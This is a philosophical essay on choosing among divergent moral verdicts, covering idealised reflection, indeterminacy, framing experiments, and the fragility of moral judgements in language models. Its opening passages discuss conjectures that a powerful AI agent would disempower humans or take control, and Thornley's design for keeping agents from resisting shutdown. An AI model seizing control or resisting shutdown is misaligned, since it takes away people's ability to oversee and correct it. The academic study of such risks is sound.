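Eckersley lists what a machine could do when two options are unranked: do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He considers none of these ideal, and finds probabilities more flexible because they allow further rules. A machine might, for example, take the option most likely to be best if its lead over the next is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. The foundation's trustees had hoped for advice, but A and C are equally likely to be best in their case, so under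 this rule the machine would have to ask them to decide.

He also conjectures that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended objective will, in almost all cases, try to disempower others who might get in its way. He conjectures that a powerful agent that is uncertain of its objective won't do this unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, but supports them by comparison with human politics, where totalitarian movements have often been sure of their moral views.

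The second conjecture is doubtful for a machine that acts on unanimous comparisons. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for very different ends. If taking control from people increased utility on every function in the set, the machine would rank it above leaving people in charge, however uncertain it was about everything else. The exception in the conjecture could then cover most of the dangerous cases. Uncertainty would give better protection if some functions in the set placed direct value on people's control over their own affairs, but the added protection would come from the content of those functions.

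Later writers have focused more on whether incomplete preferences are rational and how engineers could use them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that designers could build limited, tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. They also think that a single reward function misrepresents people who haven't traded their values off against one another, and mention vectors and intervals of utility as alternatives. But they doubt that preferences of any form are the right target, so they don't propose sets as a complete solution. They think an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated.

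Thornley has proposed using unranked options to keep an AI agent from resisting shutdown. The agent would have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because a small benefit from running longer would make the agent prefer to do so, whereas a lack of ranking can remain despite small benefits. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proved that, given some further conditions, such an agent would choose as if it ignored how likely it was to run for each length of time. He selects the unranked pairs for safety, so they don't depend on disagreement between deliberations. An agent built to carry out the trustees' ten verdicts would leave outcomes unranked wherever the runs disagreed, which need not be where a lack of preference makes it safer.

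## Whether divergent verdicts are uncertainty at all, from 2021

To take an expected value over the ten verdicts, the trustees have to give each type of verdict a probability of being right. This makes sense only if one of them could be right. Otherwise, a credence of 0.5 in type 1 isn't a credence in anything. So before the trustees choose a method, they need to know what the split between the runs means, and it could mean at least three things.

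- Ignorance of the moral truth: there is a fact about how to weigh future people against present ones, whatever anybody would conclude about it. The runs are like thermometers that disagree, and some of them must be wrong.
- Ignorance of one's own conclusion: what matters is what the trustees themselves would conclude after the best possible reflection. There is a fact about this too, but the ten runs were only rough versions of that reflection.
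- Indeterminacy: equally good reflections end in different places, and there is no further fact about which verdict is the trustees' own.

People who define value by ideal reflection can think of the trustees as ignorant of their own conclusion only if one reflection counts as the best. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that there may be no best reflection.

### Which reflection counts

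Carlsmith examined the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of idealisation. The "because" means that the result of this process makes the thing valuable for her. If the process only helped her notice values that were there anyway, its result would just be evidence of a moral truth.

If a machine has the goal of making paperclips written into its code, we can improve its knowledge and check that the goal is still there. Human values are a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, so there is nothing similar to hold fixed. On this view, a person's values are whatever the idealisation produces, so we can't require it to leave her values unchanged or to lead her to some truth about value that exists apart from the result. Yet some processes clearly don't count as idealisation, such as a blow to the head that leaves her wanting to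 eat bricks.

Other cases are less clear. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, even though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Before reading it she would call the change brainwashing, but afterwards she would say the book had opened her eyes. Carlsmith considers three ways to decide whether her idealisation should include reading it.

- We could appeal to a standard that doesn't depend on her attitudes, such as full information. But information doesn't tell her how much weight to give simple principles over intuitions about cases. A being who could take in all the facts might also be too strange for her to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why.
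- We could appeal to her present attitudes towards ways of reflecting. But she may be torn about those as well, and it isn't obvious why they should overrule everything else she cares about. She also could never be mistaken about how to reflect.
- We could appeal to the attitudes she would have if she were idealised. This is circular, like holding a vote on the best voting procedure by using the best voting procedure. It is also too easy to satisfy, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could approve of the brainwashing.

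He also raises an objection he calls passivity. Suppose someone believes that she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and then becomes fully informed. To find out what she should do, she has to ask what she would do in the situation she is already in, but she is waiting for the answer before she acts. At some point she has to choose without copying a better version of herself.

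Carlsmith concludes that our hypothetical selves are advisers, with only the authority we give them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow such a self.

Reflection can still be useful. One reader suggested idealising in small steps, each of which approves the next, starting with obvious improvements such as removing the pressure of an emergency. That seems sensible, although the reader accepted that the hard questions return once the obvious improvements are made. Carlsmith also allows that different procedures might converge, and that if they don't, his possible selves may still agree on a lot, for example because hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks.

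The trustees can therefore still be ignorant of their own conclusion in a limited way. They could agree to do one long final run and follow its verdict. There would then be a fact about what that run would conclude, and they could have credences about it. But the verdict would be authoritative because they had decided to follow it, and they could have picked a different final run.

### Values that nobody has finished defining

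Gloor (2022), in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, draws on Carlsmith's argument and proposes replacing the term "moral uncertainty" with three narrower ones. *Deferring to moral reflection* means giving less weight to one's present intuitions than to the values one would have if perfectly wise and informed. A person has *under-defined values* if even complete knowledge of her would not identify a unique set of values as hers. *Metaethical uncertainty* is uncertainty about moral realism, the view that there is a moral truth independent of anyone's attitudes.

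A person's values can be under-defined in two ways. She might still be undecided even if she knew everything relevant, or she might confidently adopt very different values on different runs because of subtle changes in the procedure. The foundation's ten runs look like the second case.

To explain how this could happen, Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment (the options available to the person reflecting) and a strategy (how she uses them). His favourite environment is something like a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser that tries to be neutral about values. She can run simulations of herself, for example to learn what she would have valued if she had read the same philosophers in a different order. When she has finished, she gives the adviser a precise description of her values.

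Deliberation strategies range from open-minded, where a person learns as much as she can without committing herself, to conservative, where she protects convictions she already has. Every strategy has to become more conservative eventually, or it would never produce a result. If there is a moral truth, she should commit herself when she sees it, but if there isn't, Gloor thinks no time to commit is correct for everybody.

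As with Christiano's simulated person, setting up the procedure already requires judgements about values. Years alone might distort her thinking, but if she brings in people she loves, she may become more sympathetic to their values. In Gloor's mansion the rest of the world is paused, so nobody is suffering while she thinks. He suggests she might then care less about urgent problems and more about planning a good distant future. If the foundation's runs took place in such an environment, the environment might have moved some of them from type 1 to type 2.

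Because of this, Gloor thinks it can be reasonable to form some convictions before reflecting further. The AI researcher Wei Dai objected that he was still confused about basic questions such as the nature of consciousness, and asked how it could be safe to form convictions in that state. He also didn't see how a conviction would survive a persuasive argument against it, unless he avoided hearing the argument. Gloor replied that a conviction need only be a confident expectation of not changing one's mind, and that some questions can't wait. For instance, someone who is still deciding how much of her life to devote to other people already lives by some answer. Wei Dai's caution seems right for questions where a discovery could change what the options are. It is less persuasive for the trustees if long reflection has already given them the relevant arguments and they still disagree about how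 to weigh them.

*I'm an anti-realist because I think morality is underdetermined*, a shorter post by Gloor, argues that a person's own values need not be under-defined just because morality is, though people sometimes assume they must be. He expects experts to agree up to a point, after which some will leave their values open and others will make different choices. His longer essay compares this to athletic fitness. A marathon runner can know that "fit" could equally well describe a sprinter, and still train for marathons.

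### What realists can reply

A realist can accept all of this about reflection and still think that the trustees are ignorant of the moral truth, because divergent verdicts don't show that there is no such truth.

In *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, Gloor asks how someone who can't see what the moral truth is can be confident that it exists. One reply is that there must be some moral truth because a few moral claims are self-evident, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent children. Gloor is willing to grant this, but points out that it gives no reason to expect an answer to disputed questions, such as those in population ethics. Another reply is that we can see the outline of something before we can identify it. Someone who glimpses a large grey animal behind the bushes can be certain it is there without knowing whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino. Gloor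 answers that mathematics and chemistry turned out to have a definite subject matter because they have agreed methods, which moral philosophy lacks.

This weakens the analogy but doesn't show that questions about values have no answers. People could sensibly believe that there was a fact about what stars are made of long before anyone had a method for finding out. But Gloor's main target is confident realism, and his argument seems to show that someone with no idea how to settle these questions should be unsure whether they have answers.

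He thinks the test of realism is whether well-informed, careful people would converge. A realist who believes moral truth is independent of what anyone would conclude can reject this test. But if careful deliberators don't tend to converge on the truth, their verdicts are poor evidence of it, and the trustees had little reason to run idealised deliberations.

In *Metaethical Implications*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue from the other direction. They think it would be incredible to deny that people can be uncertain about fundamental moral questions. They use this against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are something like desires rather than beliefs, because it is hard to explain how a desire can be uncertain. The argument is less of a threat to Gloor, who accepts that people feel uncertain and tries to say what they are uncertain about.

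A realist can also accept some indeterminacy. The realist Derek Parfit thought some normative questions might have no answer, just as there may be no answer to whether a man with a little hair is bald. So the trustees can't settle what their split means just by deciding whether they are realists.

Some people act as if realism were true because they think their choices would matter less otherwise. According to Gloor, whether this wager makes sense depends on what they would give up. A trustee who finds every choice between the verdicts arbitrary loses nothing by reflecting further in case there is a truth to find. But a trustee who is already committed to helping people alive now would risk something she cares about as much as she would care about a moral truth.

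### Choosing when there is no right verdict

If the trustees don't know the moral truth, their credence in type 1 is the probability that its verdict is true, and there could even be a fact about how its unit of value compares with those of the other types. If they instead don't know what they themselves would conclude, their credence is the probability that the final run would return type 1. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is a natural choice in both cases, if they can find an exchange rate between the types' units.

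Under indeterminacy, it is much less clear what to do with credences. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, describes someone who may have promised at a party to vote for Mary. She remembers exactly what she said and how drunk she was, but it was a borderline case of promising. It seems odd for her to gather evidence about whether she promised, or to hope that she didn't, because she knows all the facts there are. What she should believe depends on what indeterminacy is, and philosophers disagree about that:

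- On one theory, every borderline case has a hidden answer that nobody can know. She is then uncertain in the ordinary way, and can use credences.
- On another, "she promised" is neither true nor false, and she should have no confidence in it or in its negation.
- A third theory makes it both true and false, so she should be fully confident of both.
- If truth comes in degrees, the statement may be 60% true, and her confidence should be 60% as well.

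Williams doubts that the usual version of the first theory works for moral words. According to that version, we don't know where a word's boundary lies because the boundary would move if people used the word slightly differently. But "permissible" seems to mean the same thing even in communities that apply it very differently.

If truth comes in degrees, the trustees can have weights without being uncertain about anything. Suppose they count each run as one acceptable way of making their values precise, and measure how true a statement is by the proportion of runs in which it holds. "A is best" and "C is best" are then both half true, and "B is best" isn't true at all. Williams suggests choosing an option that is permissible to the highest degree. If only the best option is permissible, A and C tie.

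But he also describes a way to apply degrees to value. He imagines a bird that wants as many blue objects as possible, and he counts an object that is 60% blue as 0.6 of a blue object. If the trustees similarly weight the value of each grant on the 0 to 1 scale, they get the same totals as under range normalisation. B therefore wins, even though the same degrees of truth exclude it when applied to permissibility.

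Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, defends a different approach that doesn't use the weights. On this approach, a rational person resolves the indeterminacy capriciously and may choose anything that isn't definitely wrong, but her choice constrains her later ones. Nobody can criticise her choice without taking a side on a question that has no answer. The trustees could settle on A or C, but they would then have to treat similar choices the same way, which would stop them from trading A for C and then C for a worse version of A. If they ought to do what is best, they couldn't choose B unless mixtures of the verdicts also counted as acceptable ways of making their values precise.

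Moss objects to Williams's theory in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* and denies that rationality includes any basic requirements linking what a person does at different times. Suppose all the trustees retire after choosing A. Their successors inherit the same ten verdicts, and it is hard to see why a choice that could just as reasonably have gone the other way should bind them. But if it doesn't, the foundation may end up with a grant that every run ranks below one it could have had.

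### Compromise as a policy

A set of utility functions seems to suit indeterminacy best, because it leaves A and C unranked and doesn't imply a hidden answer. But if Carlsmith is right, the trustees are entitled to create an answer. The usual choice rules for sets would let them pick A. However, the full set can't represent that they now rank A above C, having thought about it and committed themselves to people alive now. To represent that ranking, they would have to remove some of the functions, and no run's verdict would have required this.

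The objection to averages is that they estimate how good a grant is when nobody knows which verdict is right, and under indeterminacy there is nothing to estimate. But people also use weighted averages to share influence. Two friends planning a holiday can give some weight to what each of them likes without wondering whose tastes are correct. Gloor says that someone who finds the choice between several defensible moral views arbitrary might use a moral parliament like this, as an ad hoc way of dealing with indecision rather than a response to uncertainty about facts.

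Later work on whole societies reaches a similar position. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in its 2025 essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that if anti-realism is true, there is little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to end in the same place. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters would have to decide which kind of experience is best. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought puts more hope in partial agreement combined with trade or compromise than in everyone coming to share the right view. People can gain from a trade even if there is no fact about which of them has the right values.

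This seems an adequate defence of averaging as a policy, but it changes what the weights represent. If the trustees were ignorant of something, they could use evidence to check whether 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 were the right weights. Under indeterminacy they have to decide which weights are fair, and more than one answer is plausible. B wins with 0.6 if every run gets equal weight, but C wins if every type of verdict does, with about 0.67 against 0.5 for B and 0.33 for A. A trustee with a firm conviction may also see no reason to compromise with the other verdicts, just as the marathon runner has no reason to spend a third of her time on sprints.

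### An eleventh run

Suppose the trustees do one more run and get a type 3 verdict. What they should learn from it depends on what the split means.

If they don't know the moral truth, the run is evidence about it, and its strength depends on how reliable the runs are. Suppose they start with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in types 1, 2 and 3. They think that a run has a 60% chance of returning the true type and a 20% chance of returning each of the others, and that the new run is independent of the first ten. To update, they multiply each credence by the probability of a type 3 result if that type were true. This gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Dividing by the total of 0.28 gives new credences of about 0.36, 0.21 and 0.43, so the credence in type 3 has more than doubled.

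If they don't know their own conclusion, what they should do depends on which run this was. If it was the final run they had agreed to follow, they now know their conclusion and should choose C. If it was another rough version, it should only change their prediction of the final run. The simplest prediction uses each type's share of the runs, and type 3's share rises from two in ten to three in eleven.

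| | Weights on types 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the eleventh run | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| After it, as evidence of a moral truth | 0.357, 0.214, 0.429 | 0.357 | 0.457 | 0.643 |
| After it, as another rough version | 0.455, 0.273, 0.273 | 0.455 | 0.555 | 0.545 |

The totals use the 0-to-1 scale. The trustees switch from B to C if they treat the run as evidence of this reliability about a moral truth, but B stays narrowly ahead if they only use the same run to predict their own conclusion.

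Under indeterminacy, the run doesn't make any verdict more likely to be right. The set still contains the same three functions, and trustees who have already committed to A have no new reason to reconsider. If they have agreed on a compromise that weights every run equally, the weights change as in the last row of the table, but only because of that agreement.

They could still learn from further runs. A verdict of a new type would show that their values were less settled than they had thought. A long series of type 3 verdicts from very different starting points would suggest that something had gone wrong in the eight runs that returned other verdicts, and that there was an answer after all. That possibility gives trustees a reason to keep going if they don't know whether their question has an answer, but not if they are sure it has none. The series would be much weaker evidence, though,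 if all the runs shared a bias.

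## How far deliberations diverge in experiments, and what a share of runs is worth, 2012 to 2026

Nobody has carried out an idealised deliberation, so there are no data on how often ten of them would disagree or whether they would share a bias. But researchers have studied how philosophers judge the same cases in different orders, run computer simulations of reflection from thousands of starting points, and repeatedly put the same moral questions to language models. Their results give some idea of how much a verdict can depend on how a deliberation begins.

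### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of hypothetical cases in varying order. The order affected all the groups about equally, which suggests that training in ethics does not protect people from framing. Some cases tested the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming her as a side effect. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, with 62% accepting double effect after one order and 46% after the other.

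Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether those philosophers might have answered in haste or not known the cases well. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

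In one pair of cases, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In Switch, the person diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in Push, they push a hiker in front of it. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after Push. The two acts received the same rating from 24% of participants when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first.

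Wording had a larger effect. In another case, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. On the first case of this type they saw, 79% of the philosophers who read about deaths chose the gamble, compared with 32% of those who read about lives saved. So, sampling error aside, at least 47% of the philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the other version. For non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

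Telling participants to reflect raised the median time they spent on the first boxcar case from 49 to 98 seconds. Those told to reflect gave the two boxcar acts the same rating 39% of the time, compared with 54% for the other participants. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced the effects of order or wording. They also didn't find smaller effects among philosophers who specialised in ethics, claimed expertise on these cases or said they already had stable opinions about them, though these groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest difference.

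Some of these shifts may be reasonable, because a person can learn something from the first case that bears on the second. Also, "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the safe programme look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this reading explains the shifts, because it should have affected answers to the second case in the same way, but those answers moved towards the ones given under the opposite wording. They also failed to replicate their earlier finding that the order of cases affects whether philosophers endorse the doctrine of double effect. This time 59% endorsed it after one order and 62% after the other. General principles may therefore be steadier than judgements about cases.

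The experiments show that expertise and only a minute and a half of reflection are not enough to remove these effects, but they can't show what a much longer deliberation would do. Someone who had years could notice that her answer changed with the wording and ask which answer to keep.

### Simulated reflection from thousands of starting points

A computer model can carry reflection through to the end, but only by simplifying it drastically. The usual subject is reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting her judgements about cases and her general principles to each other until they fit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a model that works like this:

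1. The agent begins with some commitments, which are sentences she accepts from a fixed pool. A list of valid arguments says which sentences follow from which.
2. Given her commitments, she adopts the theory with the highest score, where a theory is a consistent set of principles.
3. Given that theory, she revises her commitments to whichever set scores highest.
4. She repeats the last two steps until neither changes anything.

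The score is a weighted sum of how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how much it derives from few principles, and how close the commitments stay to the ones she started with. No step can lower the score and there are only finitely many states, so the process always stops. Beisbart and colleagues tried four starting points on one small example, mainly to show that the method can be made precise.

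Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran the model on a much larger scale. In one of his illustrations, an agent believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a trolley to kill one workman instead of five, and that nobody may shove a man in front of the trolley to stop it. The principle that one must not kill someone to save five people fits the first and third beliefs but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 for accounting for her commitments, 0.35 for having a systematic theory and 0.10 for staying close to her initial commitments, the agent adopts the principle and gives up the second belief, though with different weights she might have kept it.

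For his main test, he generated 13,000 random sets of arguments over seven sentences each, and gave each set two random starting points. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, which has the highest possible score and a theory that implies exactly what the agent accepts. Of those, 10,440 (77%) led to only one. The others could lead to several, because the model breaks ties at random. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to only one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) both led to the same one.

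Nearly three quarters of these pairs ended with different positions, even though both agents had the same arguments and the same scoring rule. The agents did tend to move closer together, as only 7% of the paired starting positions were consistent with each other, compared with 31% of the paired equilibria. Freivogel also took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points in each. In the median set, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, with just 22 different equilibria among them. However, in all 30 sets, every sentence was part of some equilibrium and its negation was part of another.

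Agreement depended partly on how much weight he gave to systematic theories, with more weight making more of the equilibria compatible. As Carlsmith pointed out, information alone doesn't determine how much weight such theories deserve, so some of the convergence came from a choice that reasonable people could make differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, separately modelled a whole community. They guaranteed that every agent would reach an equilibrium, but still found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

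The simulations also give a reason to distrust counting runs. In the set of arguments that Freivogel describes in detail, 1,143 starting points led to 22 equilibria. The median equilibrium attracted 23 starting points, but the average was about 52, so a few equilibria attracted far more than the rest. If someone had picked starting points at random, those few would have come up most often, but that would have shown only that many combinations of opinions lead to them, including combinations nobody holds.

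The simulated agents only rearrange seven sentences that have no content, whereas real deliberators can gather evidence, have new experiences and talk to one another. The percentages are therefore not evidence of how often people would agree. The model does show that agents can follow the same careful procedure, make no mistakes, and still reach different conclusions.

### The same question to a language model

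Language models come closest to what the trustees did, because anyone can ask one the same question thousands of times. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 judgements on everyday dilemmas from four models, changing how each story was told but not the conflict in it. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but flipped when the story was told from a different point of view. The flips were most common in morally ambiguous cases, and more common where a model had given different verdicts on identical wording, so repeating a question unchanged gives some warning of how fragile the answer is.

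Other studies changed other things. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) tested rewordings that used negation but kept a dilemma's content, and many of the models did not keep their position. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports that models were inconsistent across framings even when the prompt held them to a single school of ethics. (The framings in that study introduced slightly different moral tensions, so some of the inconsistency may have been justified.)

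Training a model to be consistent in one respect doesn't necessarily make it consistent in others. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to keep its moral judgements when the material was reordered. On a test that presents a conflict from each side, it still sided with whoever was telling the story, whichever side that was, 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before the training. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced the figure to 26.8%.

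Several groups have also let models argue with one another. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Claude and Gemini each changed their first verdict on about a third of the dilemmas they debated. Agreement depends heavily on the rules of the debate. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), models playing different stakeholders reached full consensus in only 6% of debates after three rounds of plain argument over a fixed list of actions. When the experimenters merged everyone's demands into a single proposal and forced a vote to accept or reject it, 78 of 82 debates (95.1%) ended in full consensus. The agents had agreed to a compromise, but they may not have come to share the same values.

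Agents can also reach consensus because the majority's view spreads. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) put questions that were not specifically moral to groups of three agents. By the twelfth round of debate, 94–99% of the groups that started divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose agents reflected instead of debating. Where a two-to-one split became unanimous, the group settled on the original majority's answer on 73–83% of questions, and sometimes that answer was wrong. Treating such a group as three concurring runs therefore counts one result three times.

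Debate can end outside the range of opinions it started from. In the standard mathematical models of group opinion, people repeatedly average their views with others', so the result stays within that range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that some families of language models don't always follow this pattern. If idealised deliberators did the same, the trustees couldn't assume that a joint deliberation among their ten would end in a mixture of the existing verdicts.

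These models were commercial or experimental systems answering short prompts, not deliberators under ideal conditions. The four that van Nuenen tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may be more consistent. Repeated answers from one model come from the same training, so they are poor evidence of what independent deliberators would conclude. The studies are more useful as a warning about method, since changes of narrator, negation and debating rules all altered the results.

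### What ten runs can measure

Suppose that framing was not a problem, and that each of the foundation's runs was an independent draw from the same process. The trustees would still know little about how often that process returns type 1. Statisticians often describe this kind of uncertainty with a Wilson interval, which contains every long-run share that is reasonably compatible with the count. A 95% interval keeps a possible share p if the observed share, p̂, is within 1.96 standard errors of it:

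|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The interval is about 0.24 to 0.76 for five runs in ten, 0.11 to 0.60 for type 2's three runs, and 0.06 to 0.51 for type 3's two runs.

These ranges are wide enough to change the grant decision. On the 0-to-1 scale, with types 2 and 3 keeping their relative weights, B is best only if type 1's weight is between about 43% and 67%. The trustees should choose C at 24% and A at 76%. If type 1 kept appearing in half of the runs, they would need about 185 runs before the whole interval fell within the range where B is best.

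In practice the runs would not be independent, because they would share framings, deliberators or both. If every pair of runs has a correlation of ρ, then n runs measure the average only as precisely as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from adding up the variance of the runs. Each of the n runs contributes its own variance, σ², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes another ρσ². Dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the average, which is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With m independent runs it would be σ²/m, and setting the two equal gives the formula.

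With ρ at 0.5, the foundation's ten runs are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent runs. A hundred would be equivalent to 1.98, and no number of runs could be equivalent to more than 2. With ρ at 1, roughly the position of agents who have debated until they all agree, any number of runs is equivalent to one.

A correlation of 0.5 would arise if the trustees tossed a coin to choose one of two framings, used it for every run, and the framings gave type 1 verdicts about 15% and 85% of the time. The philosophers' answers to the disease case imply a smaller correlation. They chose the gamble 79% of the time under one wording and 32% under the other, so each rate is 0.235 away from the average of 0.555. The correlation between people who all read the same randomly chosen wording is then 0.235² / (0.555 × 0.445), or about 0.22. Ten such people are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and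 an unlimited number about 4.5.

The trustees can reduce the problem by using more framings. If runs with different framings are independent and runs with the same framing have a correlation of 0.5, then two runs on each of five framings are worth about 6.7 independent runs, compared with 1.8 for ten runs on one framing. They should also record which framing each run used, because five type 1 verdicts in ten could mean either that every framing gives a mixture or that one framing always gives type 1 and another never does. In the second case, the trustees have in effect only two results.

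### Whose framings?

More runs and more framings reduce the error that comes from chance. But the share the trustees are trying to measure depends on which framings they use, and a larger sample doesn't determine which ones they should use.

Suppose the trustees use two framings, one about abandoning people who need help today and one about whether a person's date of birth should matter. The first gives type 1 verdicts 80% of the time and the second 20%. With equal numbers of runs on each, type 1 gets half of the verdicts. The trustees then split the second framing in two, because a question about people born in a hundred years differs from one about people born in a thousand, and do the same number of runs on each of the three. If both new versions give type 1 verdicts 20% of the time, type 1's share falls to 40%.

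| Framings, with equal runs on each | Type 1's share | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One present, one future | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Two present, one future | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| One present, two future | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The totals use the 0-to-1 scale, and types 2 and 3 again keep their relative weights. The trustees switch from B to C because they subdivided a framing, although nobody has learned anything about the grants. Further runs would only make them more certain of the 40%.

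They could fix the total weight for each group of similar framings and divide it within the group, much as one can divide an option's weight among its copies in variance normalisation. But then they have to decide which framings belong together and whether the two groups deserve equal weight. The second decision is close to the question about present and future people that they wanted the deliberations to answer.

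Putting both framings into every run would help, since a deliberator who has considered both is better placed than one who has seen only one. The order could still matter. In the disease case, seeing the opposite wording first moved people's answers towards the middle, but the two groups still disagreed. The trustees could therefore randomise the order and report the result for each framing alongside the average. In this example, type 1's share is 0.8 under one framing and 0.2 under the other, so A wins under the first, C wins under the second, and B wins only on the average.

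### Matching an ideal agent

A share of runs is at most evidence for a credence, and there is a principle that says what the evidence should be about. *Whose expected value?*, an essay about how effective altruists talk about expected value, calls it Ideal Reflection. An ideal agent in this sense has the same evidence as we do but reasons vastly better. If E is our expectation and E* is hers, the principle is that

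E[X] > E[Y] exactly when E[E*[X]] > E[E*[Y]].

We should expect more value from X than from Y if and only if our expectation of the ideal agent's estimate is higher for X. Suppose a trustee estimates that one programme will save 600 lives and another 1,000. She is sure the ideal agent would agree about the first, but thinks there is a 50% chance that it would find a flaw in the case for the second and expect that programme to save nobody. Her expectation of the ideal agent's estimate is then 600 lives for the first programme and 500 for the second, so she should expect the first to do more good.

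Philosophers already had similar principles, for instance that a person should believe now whatever she knows her future self will believe. A future self may have new evidence, but here the evidence stays the same and only the reasoning improves.

An ideal agent would know that the two versions of the disease case describe the same outcomes, so she would give the same answer to both. The average of 79% and 32% just reflects using the two wordings equally often, so the trustees should not read it as the probability that she would gamble. To use the philosophers' answers as evidence, they would need a view about which wording misleads people more.

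*Whose expected value?* suggests that the principle would leave people much less certain about the effects of their actions. But uncertainty about what a better reasoner would think doesn't by itself change a ranking. If the trustee thought the ideal agent was as likely to raise the estimate of 1,000 by a given amount as to lower it by that amount, her expectation would stay at 1,000. To change her ranking, she needs a reason to think that the missing considerations would on balance raise or lower the estimate, or that she can't assign them probabilities at all.

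In the example, both estimates are in lives saved. But the foundation's verdicts disagree about what is valuable, so the trustees need a common unit, as they did for expected choiceworthiness, before they can average the estimates of different possible ideal agents.

The other obstacle is that there may be no single ideal agent. *Whose expected value?* itself raises this problem and cites Carlsmith's argument that no process of reflection is privileged. If one ideal agent puts A above C and another puts C above A, nobody can match both. If one of the two is the real ideal, the trustees can average over them. If there is no fact about which one is, they could keep both in a set, which leaves A and C unranked. The essay similarly suggests that an indeterminate ideal may make our own expectations indeterminate and leave us clueless about what to do. A commenter replies that the principle is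 too general to guide anyone until they add assumptions about what they value, but those assumptions are exactly what the trustees have trouble settling.

### Credences that change with the option

So far each verdict has had one weight, whichever grant the trustees were judging. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that weights should depend on the situation, and can even differ between the options in a single choice. They argue that a theory that judges acts by their consequences deserves less weight when nobody has the time or information to predict those consequences. They also give less weight to a theory made of rules in situations its writers didn't foresee, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park where vehicles are banned.

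In their example, a small firefighting robot called FROBO is in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It can deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that may save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient who will otherwise die. The robot has 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which requires calculating the consequences of each act, and 40% in a two-level theory, which requires following a rule where one applies and calculating consequences where none does. The two-level theory has a rule for the right room (save lives wherever possible) but none for the left.

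FROBO has little computing power, so its calculations are unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever it relies on a calculation, then rescale the credences for each room to add up to 1.

1. For the left room, both theories calculate. The credences become 0.06 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, so nothing changes.
2. For the right room, only act utilitarianism calculates. The credences become 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87.

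| | Credence for left room | Value of left room | Credence for right room | Value of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level theory | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

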